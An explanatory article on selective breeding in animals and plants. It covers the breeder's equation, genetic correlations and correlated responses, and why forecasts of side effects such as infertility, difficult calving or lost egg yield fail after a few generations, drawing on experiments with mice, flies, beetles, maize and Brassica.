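# Selective Breeding: Its Side Effects and the Limits of Predicting Them

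## What selective breeding is and what breeders expect from it

Selective breeding, or artificial selection, is the practice of choosing which animals or plants reproduce based on a trait people want to change. Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, describes an Edinburgh experiment in which researchers bred the lightest mice in each litter for 23 generations, until the small mice weighed about 38% less than mice from unselected lines. By then, their overall productivity, which combines fertile matings, litter size and survival to weaning, had dropped to about half that of the unselected mice, although the researchers had not selected for lower productivity.

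People have bred animals and plants selectively since prehistory, and in the eighteenth century the English farmer Robert Bakewell made the practice more systematic with his sheep and cattle. Selective breeding usually moves the chosen trait in the intended direction. The changes that accompany it are harder to predict, as breeders noticed long before anyone could explain why.

In the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), "Variation Under Domestication", Charles Darwin observed that pigeons with short beaks have small feet and pigeons with long beaks have large ones. A pigeon fancier who breeds for short beaks will therefore probably get small feet as well. Darwin claimed more generally that a man who goes on selecting any peculiarity "will almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure". From 1861 he replaced "unconsciously" with "unintentionally", as the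 comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows. The new word is more accurate, because a breeder can know about the small feet without having wanted them. Darwin called the phenomenon "correlation of growth", meaning that "the whole organisation is so tied together during its growth and development" that a change in one part modifies others. This describes the phenomenon more than it explains it, as Darwin admitted. He called the laws of correlation mysterious and the laws of inheritance "quite unknown".

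The explanation came with quantitative genetics, the statistical study of traits that vary by degree, such as weight or milk yield. R. A. Fisher laid its foundation in 1918. *Heritability Estimation Approaches Utilizing Genome‐Wide Data* describes how he split the variation in a trait into a genetic and an environmental part without knowing any of the specific genes involved. This gave breeders a way to predict the effects of selection.

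### What parents pass on

A locus is a place in the genome, and alleles are the variants found there. An animal carries two copies of most loci, one from each parent. It is homozygous at a locus if the two copies match and heterozygous if they differ. Its alleles make up its genotype, and the trait a breeder can measure is its phenotype.

Suppose one locus affects the weight of a mouse. A mouse with two copies of allele *a* weighs 20 grams, and each copy of allele *A* in place of an *a* adds 2 grams, so the genotypes *aa*, *Aa* and *AA* weigh 20, 22 and 24 grams. This effect is additive, meaning that each allele contributes the same amount whichever allele it is paired with. If *A* is instead dominant, one copy has the same effect as two, so *Aa* and *AA* mice both weigh 24 grams. Allele *a* is then recessive, meaning that its effect shows only in mice with two copies.

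The difference matters because a parent passes on only one allele from each pair. When two *Aa* mice mate, a quarter of their young are *AA*, half are *Aa* and a quarter are *aa*. In the additive case, the parents weigh 22 grams and their young average the same. In the dominant case, the parents weigh 24 grams, but their young average only 23 because a quarter of them are 20-gram *aa* mice. The lost gram came from how the parents' alleles were paired, and reproduction broke up those pairs. Something similar happens with epistasis, where an allele's effect depends on the alleles at other loci. An animal can reliably transmit only the sum of its additive effects, which geneticists call its breeding value.

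Real body weight depends on a great many loci, and on food, illness and luck too. Nobody can read off the breeding value of a mouse by weighing it. Geneticists work instead with variance, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. The phenotypic variance is the spread in the measured trait. It divides into genetic variance and environmental variance, and the genetic variance divides again into an additive part and the parts due to dominance and epistasis. Heritability, written h², is the additive share of the total:

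h² = additive genetic variance ÷ phenotypic variance

A heritability of 0.4 for weight means that additive genetic differences account for 40% of the variance in weight among these mice, in these cages, on this food. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that 40% of any one mouse's weight comes from its genes. If the keeper fed the mice more evenly, the environmental variance would shrink and heritability would rise, even though no alleles had changed. A trait can also depend heavily on genes and still have a low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* uses the example of fingers. Genes build the human hand, and nearly everyone has five fingers on each, but much of the variation in that number comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

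### The breeder's equation

Take a population that averages 100 units for some trait. A breeder picks parents that average 110. The gap of 10 is the selection differential, S. Part of that gap comes from good alleles that the parents will hand on. The rest comes from things they will not hand on, such as a good start in life or a lucky pairing of alleles. Heritability gives the expected split: if h² is 0.4, then on average 4 of the 10 units are breeding value and the other 6 are not. The offspring should therefore average 104. The change of 4 units is the response, R, and the rule is

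R = h² × S

This is the breeder's equation. Another way to derive it is to plot the average of each pair's offspring against the average of the two parents. If the points follow a straight line, its slope is h², and parents who average 10 units above the population mean have offspring who average h² × 10 units above it. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* finds parts of the equation in work by Karl Pearson from 1903 and credits Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937.

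S alone is a poor guide to how hard a breeder is selecting, because it also depends on how variable the population is. Keeping the top 5% of a normally distributed population gives an S of 2.06 standard deviations, and keeping the top 25% gives 1.27. If the standard deviation is 5 in one herd and 10 in another, the strict breeder in the uniform herd gets an S of 10.3 and the lenient breeder in the variable herd gets 12.7. For this reason breeders prefer the selection intensity, i, which is S divided by the phenotypic standard deviation. The equation then takes a form that shows what a breeder can work on:

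response = intensity × accuracy × additive genetic standard deviation

Accuracy here is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the true breeding value. If the breeder measures only each candidate's own weight, accuracy equals h, the square root of heritability. The formula is still in daily use. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, a study of laying hens that crowd on top of one another, used it to estimate how much the behaviour would change if breeders kept the best 10% of birds.

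The equation holds only if allelic effects are mostly additive. Otherwise, the relationship between parents and offspring is not a straight line, and the parents' average no longer determines the offspring's average. A group of middling parents and a mixed group of very high and very low ones can then have the same average but produce offspring with different averages. The environment must also stay the same, because better feed in the second generation would raise the average even without selection.

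The parents also have to leave equal numbers of young, and this condition fails easily. The chapter gives an example with a heritability of 0.3 and a population mean of 30. Five chosen parents measure 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32, so S is 7 and the expected response is 2.1. But the most extreme parents have the fewest offspring: 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 respectively. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers S to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41, so the unweighted forecast was about 50% too high.

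The last condition is that the forecast covers a single generation. Selection changes how common the alleles are and which ones occur together, and these changes alter the variances used to calculate h². The forecast loses little accuracy at first if a trait depends on very many loci of tiny effect, as the infinitesimal model assumes. No trait fits this idealisation exactly, but according to *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs*, the model has done remarkably well across a wide range of selection experiments, and commercial breeding relies on it.

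### How a selection experiment works

To test the equation, or to check whether a side effect is real, an experimenter has to separate the effect of selection from everything else that happens over the same generations. Falconer's mouse experiment is a good model because it has all the parts needed to do this.

Falconer's experiment started with mice of mixed ancestry to provide plenty of genetic variation for selection. The mice then bred without selection for 15 generations. After different strains are crossed, alleles from the same strain tend to be inherited together (linkage disequilibrium), and the 15 generations gave them time to separate. They also gave Falconer data for estimating heritability before selection began.

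He then divided the population into six replicates. Each replicate had one line selected for high weight at six weeks of age, one selected for low weight and one unselected control. Each line had eight breeding pairs per generation.

The control lines are needed because averages can change without selection. During those 15 generations without selection, the mean weight of the mice rose and fell by much more than chance changes in their genes could explain, and one rise coincided with a new diet. An experimenter who had been selecting for weight at the time, without a control, would have attributed that rise to selection. With a control, the experimenter can subtract the control line's change from the selected line's. If the selected line goes from 100 to 104 while the control goes from 100 to 102, the response to selection is 2.

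Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, describe how Émile Maupas tested whether continued self-fertilisation drives a worm population extinct. His culture died out after nearly 50 generations, but the cause was a spike in temperature. A second culture, allowed to outcross and kept in the same conditions, would have helped him separate the effect of temperature from that of self-fertilisation.

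Controls do not make every problem visible, though. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* (Kruitwagen, Wertheim and Beukeboom, 2021) reports an attempt to breed a small wasp that would kill more larvae of an invasive fruit fly. The team had estimated the heritability of killing rate at 0.2. After four generations the response fitted a heritability of 0.17, but after seven the heritability was close to zero, possibly because the flies had adapted to the laboratory and become harder to kill. In that case, the wasps' environment would have been evolving too. The work was so laborious that the team could test the control lines in only two of the seven generations.

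Lines selected for high and low values of a trait share the same rooms, diets and seasons, so changes in these conditions largely don't affect the difference between them. Comparing the lines also helps in judging side effects. If another trait rises in the high line and falls in the low line, it is probably responding to selection. If it falls in both, inbreeding is a more likely cause.

Selection experiments use replicate lines because chance can make the result from a single line misleading. In a small population, some alleles become more or less common by luck alone. This is called genetic drift, and with eight breeding pairs its effect can be considerable. Falconer calculated the realised heritability of each line, which is its observed response per unit of selection applied. For upward selection over the first ten generations, this ranged from 25% to 46% among the six replicates, and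 for downward selection from 16% to 50%. One replicate showed almost no downward response in ten generations, and another hardly moved upward for the first five.

Averaged over the six replicates, the response was nearly linear for ten generations, and the realised heritability for the distance between high and low lines was 37%, give or take 3. The estimate from the resemblance of parents and offspring had been about 47% to 51%, which was not significantly higher. Falconer expected some excess because mothers also influence the weight of their young in ways that aren't genetic. A second method of estimating heritability from the same base population gave 17% for females and 5.5% for males, with errors so wide that he thought it nearly worthless for prediction. The equation predicted the response well here, but its accuracy depended on the estimate of h² used.

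Teotónio and colleagues simulated experiments with two, five and fifteen populations per treatment and found that reliable detection required a moderate to high number of replicates and large samples from each. Replication matters even more for side effects. Falconer points out that with only one high line and one low line, one can never be sure that a difference in another trait is connected to the selected trait. If the difference appears in the same direction in every replicate, the case for a real biological connection is strong.

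### Three kinds of surprise

People tend to use the phrase "unintended consequences" of selection for at least three different ways that breeding can go wrong, which have different causes and remedies.

In Darwin's pigeons and Falconer's infertile small mice, a trait changed that nobody had selected for. Geneticists call this a correlated response. The simple breeder's equation contains only one trait, so it cannot predict such a response.

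The selected trait can also stop responding to selection. Falconer's large mice were levelling off after 23 generations, at about 12 grams above the controls. Careau et al. (2013), in *Quantitative genetics of a selection limit to behavioral evolution*, followed mice selected for wheel running through 31 generations and found that four lines under the same selection reached their limits at different times and at different levels. A forecast of continued gains can therefore fail even if nothing has gone wrong with any other trait.

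The most awkward case is when the selected trait improves but the breeder's actual aim does not. Breeders can rarely measure what they want directly. A bull gives no milk, and judging an animal's meat means killing it, so they choose by a stand-in, called the selection criterion. For milk, this might be the yield of the bull's sister. In the breeder's equation, using a stand-in lowers accuracy. Choosing a bull by one full sister gives half the accuracy, and so half the progress, of measuring the trait in the animal itself. Accuracy can also be zero or negative. A dairy farmer who wants cows that stay productive for many years but selects on first-year yield could record a gain in every generation, just as R = h²S predicts, while the cows' working lives stay the same length or get shorter.

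## How selecting for one trait changes others

Cows with alleles for high milk yield tend to produce milk with less fat. Geneticists measure this link with the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between breeding values for two traits and runs from −1 to 1. A textbook table from Macmillan gives −0.38 for milk yield and butterfat percentage in cattle. For body weight and egg production in chickens it gives −0.17, so breeding for heavier birds should slightly reduce the number of eggs. In pigs, however, the correlation between weight gain and efficiency is 0.69, so a farmer who selects only for fast gain should also get more efficient pigs.

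### Where genetic correlations come from

According to *Estimating genetic correlations in natural populations*, the size and sign of a genetic correlation depend on pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant affects two or more traits, and in some cases on linkage disequilibrium. In linkage disequilibrium, alleles at different loci occur together more or less often than they would by chance, so an allele that affects one trait tends to occur with an allele that affects another.

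Linkage disequilibrium is easiest to see after a cross. Suppose a breeder crosses a large strain of chicken that starts laying late with a small strain that starts early, and different loci control size and laying age. For the next few generations, the alleles for large size will mostly occur with the alleles for late laying, because both came from the same ancestors. Selecting the largest birds will therefore also delay laying, even though no allele affects both traits.

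Recombination gradually breaks up this arrangement. When an animal forms eggs or sperm, it shuffles the chromosomes it received from its two parents, so some eggs and sperm carry new combinations of alleles. If a fraction *c* of them carry a new combination at two loci, each generation of random mating shrinks the linkage disequilibrium between those loci to (1 − *c*) times its previous value. For loci on different chromosomes, *c* is 0.5, so the association halves every generation. Falconer's 15 generations without selection would in theory shrink such an association to about one thirty-thousandth of its original size. But for two loci so close together that only 1% of eggs and sperm carry a new combination, 86% of it would remain.

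Recombination cannot remove a correlation caused by pleiotropy, because a single allele affects both traits. Breeders can therefore run a rough test for the cause by keeping a population without selection for many generations. If the correlation fades, linkage disequilibrium was the cause. If it persists, the cause is either pleiotropy or very close linkage, which can look the same for a long time. A breeder who wants a large hen that lays early can wait for recombination to produce one if the cause is linkage disequilibrium, but needs different alleles if it is pleiotropy.

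Genetic mapping doesn't always show whether a single variant affects many traits or several neighbouring genes each affect fewer. UBC's *Two steps forward -- one step back* describes a 1995 study in which Doebley and colleagues compared maize with teosinte, its wild ancestor. They examined two quantitative trait loci, which are stretches of chromosome where genetic differences correlate with differences in a trait. One had significant effects on all nine traits they measured and the other on eight, which either explanation could account for.

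Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, describe a genetic correlation as an average over loci, weighted by how much variance each one contributes. Some loci move two traits in the same direction, some move them in opposite directions, and some affect only one. If the effects of the first two kinds cancel out, the correlation is zero even though the traits share many genes. Geneticists call this hidden pleiotropy. With a correlation of zero, a breeder can expect no side effect on average, at least at first, but the traits may not be genetically independent.

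### Double-muscled cattle and soft maize

In double-muscled cattle, such as the Belgian Blue, it is fairly clear how selection for muscle made calving harder. The gene *MSTN* encodes myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth. Belgian Blues have a deletion of 11 DNA letters in this gene, so they lack working myostatin. Their muscles develop extra fibres before birth, and the adults carry much more lean meat, the trait breeders wanted. But the calves are bulky at birth, and double-muscled cows tend to have a narrower pelvic opening, so vets deliver most Belgian Blue calves by caesarean section.

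Cattle breeders knew about the problem well before geneticists identified the gene in 1997. In *Effets secondaires indésirables de la sélection* ("undesirable side effects of selection"), Ménissier covers cattle and Roberts covers laboratory mice. Ménissier describes difficult calving as a consequence of selecting beef cattle for muscle growth in general, and gives double muscling as an example of the risks. One risk is that selection makes a gene of large effect more common despite the harm it does. Ménissier feared that the conflict between muscle growth and its side effects could eventually become irreversible.

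Roberts describes a less direct effect in mice selected for body weight. To grow fast early, the mice have to eat a lot. As they get older, their lean growth slows but their food intake does not fall to match, so they get fat. Roberts attributes the poor reproduction of large mice, especially females, mostly to this fat, though increasing homozygosity may contribute. Roberts proposes feeding the selected mice less, because separating the effects genetically would be difficult and inefficient.

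Plant breeders did manage such a separation in maize. Pavličev and Cheverud recount that breeders seeking more lysine, an essential amino acid, found a mutation called *opaque-2* that doubled the amount in the endosperm, the kernel's food store. The normal gene switches on the production of zeins, proteins that contain hardly any lysine but help make the kernel hard. Mutant kernels contain less zein and proportionally more of other proteins that are richer in lysine. They are also soft and light, taste more bitter and suffer more insect damage.

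Recombination could not have separated the high lysine content of *opaque-2* maize from the bad effects, since one mutation caused both. Breeders instead found alleles at other loci that suppressed the bad effects, an instance of epistasis, and bred them into *opaque-2* lines. The resulting maize had hard kernels and kept its high lysine content, and growers now use it worldwide. Breeders can therefore sometimes suppress a pleiotropic side effect, but doing so may depend on alleles that nobody has found yet.

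### The size of a correlated response

For most traits, no one knows the individual genes well enough to trace effects like these, so breeders predict side effects statistically by extending the breeder's equation to a second trait.

Call the selected trait 1 and the other trait 2. Selection raises the average breeding value for trait 1 by i × h₁ additive genetic standard deviations, which is intensity times accuracy, as before. For each standard deviation of that rise, the breeding value for trait 2 changes on average by r_g standard deviations. And one additive genetic standard deviation of trait 2 equals h₂ × σ₂ in the units of the trait. Multiplying these together gives the correlated response:

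CR = i · h₁ · h₂ · r_g · σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity on trait 1, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_g is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the phenotypic standard deviation of trait 2.

Suppose a poultry breeder keeps the heaviest fifth of the birds, so that i is 1.4. Body weight has a heritability of 0.36 and yearly egg number one of 0.25, which makes h₁ 0.6 and h₂ 0.5. The genetic correlation is −0.4, and egg number has a standard deviation of 10. Then

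CR = 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 10 = −1.68

The average hen of the next generation lays 1.68 fewer eggs a year, although the breeder did not select for egg number. Body weight rises by 1.4 × 0.36, or about 0.5 standard deviations, while egg number falls by about 0.17 standard deviations, a third as much. A breeder could easily miss a drop of 1.68 eggs among the ordinary differences between years, but after ten generations at the same rate, the average hen would lay nearly 17 fewer eggs a year.

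Looking at the flock may not give any warning either. The correlation between the measured weights and egg numbers, called the phenotypic correlation, depends on the environment as well as on genes:

r_P = h₁ · h₂ · r_g + e₁ · e₂ · r_E

In this formula, r_E is the correlation between the non-genetic parts of the two traits, and each e is the square root of 1 − h². Suppose good feeding makes hens both heavier and better at laying, and r_E is 0.4. The genetic term is then −0.12 and the environmental term is about +0.28, so the phenotypic correlation is +0.16. The heavier hens in this flock lay slightly more eggs than the lighter ones, but a breeder who selects them will get daughters that lay fewer.

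### Many traits at once

Real animals have more than two traits, and selection often acts on several of them together. Russell Lande's equation of 1979 handles any number:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The matrix G has the additive genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the additive genetic covariance of each pair of traits in the other cells. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly selection acts on each trait when the other listed traits stay constant. If a breeder selects on only one trait, that trait's gradient is the selection differential divided by the phenotypic variance, and all the other gradients are zero.

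The hens can serve again, with body weight in units that give it a standard deviation of 10. The additive genetic variances are 36 for weight and 25 for egg number, and the covariance is −0.4 × 6 × 5 = −12. The gradient on weight is 1.4 ÷ 10 = 0.14. This gives

change in weight = 36 × 0.14 = 5.04

change in egg number = −12 × 0.14 = −1.68

So far the matrix has only reproduced the earlier result. But suppose that hens with more eggs also leave more chicks, which puts a gradient of 0.05 on egg number. The two changes become

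change in weight = 36 × 0.14 − 12 × 0.05 = 4.44

change in egg number = −12 × 0.14 + 25 × 0.05 = −0.43

Egg number now falls even though selection favours hens that lay more, because the indirect effect of selection through weight (−1.68) outweighs the direct effect on egg number (+1.25). The matrix form makes it possible to combine the effects of selection on every trait and to see how much of each change is direct. It is also the basis of the selection indexes that breeders use to limit harm.

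### Estimating genetic correlations from relatives

Geneticists cannot observe breeding values, so they estimate genetic correlations from the resemblance between relatives. In a common design, breeders mate each of many males to several females. Half-sisters that share only a father resemble one another mainly because of the alleles they inherited from him. If the fathers with heavier daughters also tend to have daughters that lay fewer eggs, this indicates a negative genetic correlation between body weight and egg number.

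Czesak, Fox and Wolf (2006), in *Experimental Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, used this design with a seed beetle that lays larger eggs on paloverde seeds than on acacia seeds. They treated egg size on the two plants as two traits and asked how much selection on one would change the other. They mated 127 males to about three females each, which produced 404 families. Each daughter laid on only one kind of seed, so they compared the two traits between sisters. They estimated the genetic correlation at 0.99, with a standard error of 0.06.

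Few estimates look that precise. NC State University's *Genetic Correlations* (2015) advises that a precise estimate needs many families with a large number of offspring in each. It gives an approximate standard error, which it takes from Falconer:

SE(r_g) = (1 − r_g²) ÷ √2 × √[SE(h₁²) × SE(h₂²) ÷ (h₁² × h₂²)]

In the hen example, suppose the breeder knows each heritability with a standard error of 0.1, which many breeders would consider usable. The formula then gives the genetic correlation of −0.4 a standard error of 0.2. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0, so the loss per generation could be anywhere from about 3.3 eggs to almost none.

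The uncertainty is this large because the correlation is a ratio calculated from a covariance and two variances. Each is estimated from fairly small differences between families, and the errors in all three carry over into the result. Bijma and Bastiaansen (2014) point out that the standard error also depends on whether both traits are measured in the same animals or in different ones. When a trait is measured in both purebred and crossbred livestock, for example, no single animal can supply both values. For small populations, NC State University recommends caution even with the standard error, because the distribution of the estimate is unknown.

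### How well the forecasts have done

The early tests were encouraging. In Britain in the late 1940s, Eric Reeve and Forbes Robertson began selecting fruit flies for long and short wings and, in separate lines, for a long and short thorax, the middle part of the body. Robertson describes the procedure in *Studies in Quantitative Inheritance*. They fixed each live, etherised fly to a small movable platform under a microscope, and a skilled operator could measure 150 to 200 flies a day. They measured up to twenty flies of each sex from each mating and kept the three most extreme. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* cites Reeve and Robertson's 1953 results as a case where the correlated responses closely fitted the expected ones.

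Wing and thorax length were a favourable case, because Robertson and Reeve had chosen them as two closely correlated measures of body size. In a 1957 experiment on the number of bristles on two parts of a fly's body, the unselected bristles responded erratically. Their number generally increased when the experimenters selected for more bristles on the other part, but did not respond when they selected for fewer. The experimenters suspected that genetic drift matters a good deal when the genetic correlation is low.

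A fixed genetic correlation doesn't fully explain even the wing experiment. When Robertson and Reeve stopped selecting in part of a long-wing line, wing length returned to the unselected level within six generations, but the thorax, which had lengthened as a side effect, stayed significantly longer than in the controls. When they repeated this ten generations later, the wings lost about half of their gain and the thorax only about a fifth. In 1952 they concluded that the genetics was too complex for any simple theory to describe, and that predicting an experiment's outcome was even harder.

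In 1954 Falconer published a test with mice that used selection in both directions between a pair of traits. He selected for body weight and measured what happened to tail length, and he also selected for tail length and measured what happened to body weight. The theory allows only one genetic correlation for the pair, so both responses should lead to the same number, and Falconer did get similar values from them. Together, two such experiments yield the realised genetic correlation without any estimate of heritability:

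r_g² = (change in tail ÷ change in weight, when selecting for weight) × (change in weight ÷ change in tail, when selecting for tail)

If these ratios were 0.5 and 0.72, for instance, their product would be 0.36 and the genetic correlation 0.6.

The predictions were less accurate for the beetles. In each line, Czesak and colleagues selected for larger or smaller eggs on one kind of seed for nine generations, then measured egg size on both kinds. Egg size on the other seed always changed in the predicted direction. But in the two replicate lines selected for larger eggs on acacia, the realised genetic correlations were only 0.45 and 0.39, so the correlated response was less than half of what the original estimate of 0.99 implied. In the other six lines, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. The team proposed that some loci affect egg size on both plants and others on only one, which can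 make the outcome depend on the plant used and on whether selection is for larger or smaller eggs. The original estimate's standard error of 0.06 did not reflect this, because it covers only the error from sampling a limited number of families.

In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested the many-trait equation on a form of *Brassica rapa*, a relative of cabbage, that completes its life cycle in under six weeks. In each of three generations, they bred from the ten tallest plants in one line, the ten shortest in another and ten random plants in a control line. They measured height, three dimensions of the flowers and the amounts of 12 scent compounds. They estimated a G matrix for all 16 traits from the control line's pedigree and used it to predict how each trait would respond to selection on height.

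Height changed in the predicted direction in both selected lines, but by less than predicted. A loss of genetic variance in height during the experiment may explain part of the shortfall in the tall line. Most of the scent compounds also changed in the predicted direction, although about half of those predictions were too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Contrary to the forecast, flowers got larger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall line. Every other trait had a positive genetic covariance with height, so the short line should have evolved smaller flowers and the tall line larger ones. Zu and colleagues suspect a trade-off in which a plant that uses fewer resources for its stem has more left for its flowers. Height and flower size will still appear to go together if plants differ mostly in how much light and nutrients they take up, because a plant that takes up a lot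 can grow both a tall stem and large flowers. This explanation is plausible, but drift could have produced some of the discrepancy, since there was only one line in each direction, with ten parents per generation.

They then applied the same matrix to an experiment in which bumblebees did the selecting. For nine generations, bees visited plants in flight cages, and the visited plants contributed offspring in proportion to the number of seeds they produced. The forecasts for height and nine of the 12 scents agreed with the observed changes, though two of these scent forecasts could not be distinguished from zero. The forecasts overestimated the changes in the flowers' dimensions.

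The matrix also helped to explain the result. The gradients for some scents, including α-farnesene, were negative, which suggests that bees tended to avoid flowers with more of them. These scents increased anyway because they had positive genetic covariances with height and other traits the bees favoured. A forecast from the direct effects alone would have got the direction of change wrong, as with the egg number of the imaginary hens.

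When hoverflies were the pollinators, most forecasts were either wrong or indistinguishable from zero. These plants had evolved to self-fertilise much more often, and Zu and colleagues think the resulting inbreeding may have altered the G matrix. Forecast quality therefore varied greatly between two experiments that used the same kind of plant, the same traits and the same matrix.

### Traits that nobody measured

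These forecasts cover only measured traits. The *Brassica* matrix has no row for root growth or disease resistance, so it can't predict whether they will change. The number of covariances to estimate grows quickly as traits are added. Sixteen traits have 120 covariances, 19 of which were not significantly different from zero in the control line. Fifty traits would have 1,225, and the breeder would need enough related plants or animals to estimate them all.

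Leaving a trait out of the matrix can also distort the forecasts for the traits in it. If bees choose flowers partly by a scent that nobody recorded, the calculation will attribute some of their preference to recorded traits that usually accompany the scent. Some side effects appear only at a later age or in different conditions. A beef breeder who records weight and muscling when cattle are one year old can forecast how those two traits will change together, but will have no data on calving until the selected heifers give birth.

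## Why forecasts of side effects fail after a few generations

Forecasts also go wrong for traits that breeders have measured carefully. A genetic correlation depends partly on allele frequencies, and selection changes those frequencies. After enough generations, the original estimates are no longer accurate for the current population.

### Mice on rich and poor diets

Falconer (1960) encountered this problem in *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* while studying a practical question. Suppose a farmer needs cattle that grow well on poor pasture. He can choose his breeding stock on that pasture or on good feed, where the best animals may stand out more clearly. If he uses good feed, he has to hope that the animals that grow best on it also have the alleles for growing well on poor pasture.

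Falconer treated growth on each diet as a separate trait, as Czesak and colleagues later did with egg size on two kinds of seed. An allele for a bigger appetite, for example, might speed up growth when food is plentiful and make no difference when it is scarce. The genetic correlation between the two traits would be 1 if growth on both diets depended on the same alleles to the same degree, and 0 if it depended on entirely different alleles. The formula for correlated responses then predicts how much of the improvement on one diet will carry over to the other.

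With equal selection intensity, selecting on rich feed improves growth on poor feed more than selecting on poor feed does only if

r_g × h_rich > h_poor

where each h is the square root of the heritability of growth on that feed. If the genetic correlation is 0.66, the heritability on rich feed has to be more than 2.3 times as high as on poor feed. In the first four generations of Falconer's experiment, the two heritabilities were 0.41 and 0.36, so the theory favoured selecting on whichever diet the animals would later live on.

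He kept four lines of mice, each with twelve breeding pairs per generation. Two lines ate the laboratory's standard food, and he selected one for fast growth and the other for slow growth. The other two lines, also selected in opposite directions, ate food diluted with ground oat husks, which reduced growth by about 20%. He chose the parents from each pair's first litter based on their growth between three and six weeks. The second litter ate the other diet, so he could measure each line's growth on both diets in every generation.

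The experiment gave two estimates of the genetic correlation, one from growth on the rich diet and one from growth on the poor diet. As in Falconer's earlier test with body weight and tail length, the two estimates should be equal. They were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13.

A true correlation cannot be higher than 1, so the estimate of 1.25 means that more improvement carried over to the rich diet than the theory allows. When mice from the lines selected on the poor diet ate the rich one, the gap in growth between the fast and slow lines widened by 0.46 grams per generation, compared with 0.53 grams in the lines selected on the rich diet. But selection on the rich diet no longer widened the gap in growth on the poor diet.

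Falconer thought that selection had probably changed the heritabilities and the genetic correlation. In the line selected for fast growth on the rich diet, the realised heritability fell from about 70% in the first four or five generations to about 12% afterwards. But the experiment had no replicate lines, and he measured an unselected control only in generation 7. The control mice grew 10% less on the poor diet than mice had at the start, so that diet seems to have lost nutritional value in storage. One of the two environments, and so one of the two traits, may have changed during the experiment.

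The final results also contradicted the theory's advice on where to select. Mice selected for fast growth on the poor diet grew as well on the rich diet as mice selected on that diet, while selection on the rich diet had not improved growth on the poor diet. The mice selected on the poor diet were also leaner, with fat making up 11.8% of carcass weight compared with 15.4%, and they seemed to be better mothers. Falconer therefore advised breeders to select in the worst conditions the animals will have to perform in.

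A better-replicated experiment did not support this rule. Nielsen and Andersen (1987) selected mice for growth on food with 19.3% or 5.1% protein. Each diet had three lines selected for high growth, three for low growth and three controls. After six generations, selecting on a diet was the best way to improve growth on that diet, as the theory predicts. The kind of hardship may matter. Falconer's poor diet mainly limited how much his mice ate, because they picked the nutritious parts out of the husks, while Nielsen and Andersen's poor diet limited protein.

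Carry-over can be large in other organisms too. In *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, Tarkington and Zufall (2024) let populations of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena* adapt to different temperatures and harmful chemicals. In many cases, the correlated response was larger than the direct one. A breeder therefore has to test the carry-over between two environments, and Falconer's results suggest testing it again after a few generations.

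### How selection can create a correlation

Falconer could show that the forecasts had failed but not why. In 1966, B. B. Bohren, W. G. Hill and Alan Robertson worked out one possible reason in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*. They used a computer to follow allele frequencies through nine generations of selection in a model with two traits and four loci. They called the traits 1 and 2, but the model is easier to follow if trait 1 is body weight in hens and trait 2 is egg number. The loci are then:

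- a weight locus, which affects only body weight
- an egg locus, which affects only egg number
- a joint locus, where one allele raises both weight and egg number
- a trade-off locus, where one allele raises weight and lowers egg number

Only the joint locus and the trade-off locus contribute to the genetic covariance, and they contribute in opposite directions. Let p be the frequency of the weight-raising allele at the joint locus and q its frequency at the trade-off locus. If every allele has an effect of one unit, then

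covariance = 2p(1 − p) − 2q(1 − q)

A locus contributes most when its two alleles are equally common and nothing once one of them has disappeared, because all the hens are then alike at that locus.

Suppose both weight-raising alleles start at a frequency of 0.2. The two contributions are 0.32 and −0.32, so the covariance and the genetic correlation are both zero. If the breeder selects for weight, both alleles become more common at the same rate and their contributions continue to cancel out. If the breeder selects for egg number, the allele at the joint locus becomes more common, but the one at the trade-off locus becomes rarer because it reduces egg number. The frequencies might then change as follows:

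| Population | Joint locus (p) | Trade-off locus (q) | Genetic covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 |
| After selection for weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 − 0.42 = 0 |
| After selection for egg number | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 |

Selection for egg number has created a positive genetic correlation between egg number and weight, so further selection for egg number will also make the hens heavier. Bohren and colleagues calculated the total effect over nine generations in which the breeder keeps the best 40% of the birds. Selection for weight changed egg number by 0.00 standard deviations, while selection for egg number raised weight by 0.77. Someone who measured the genetic correlation at the start would have predicted no side effect in either case.

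The new correlation would be temporary. The covariance would reach 0.5 if the joint allele rose to a frequency of 0.5 and the weight-raising allele at the trade-off locus disappeared. It would then shrink as the joint allele replaced its alternative, eventually leaving no variation at that locus. A breeder who measured the correlation at three times could therefore find none, then a clear one, then a weak one, even though the alleles' effects had not changed.

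A genetic correlation that starts at zero can also change when loci have unequal effects on the two traits. In another case from the model, every allele starts at a frequency of 0.5, but the joint locus affects weight twice as much as egg number, and the trade-off locus affects egg number twice as much as weight. The covariance is again zero at first. Selection for weight acts most strongly on the joint locus and soon uses up its variation. Further selection for weight then acts on the trade-off locus, which lowers egg number. Selection for egg number uses up the variation at the trade-off locus first, so it eventually raises weight. The realised genetic correlation was about −0.25 under selection for weight and 0.25 under selection for egg number.

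A breeder may measure a correlation of zero only because the effects of shared loci cancel out. Because of this hidden pleiotropy, a forecast of no side effect may hold for the next generation but fail in later ones.

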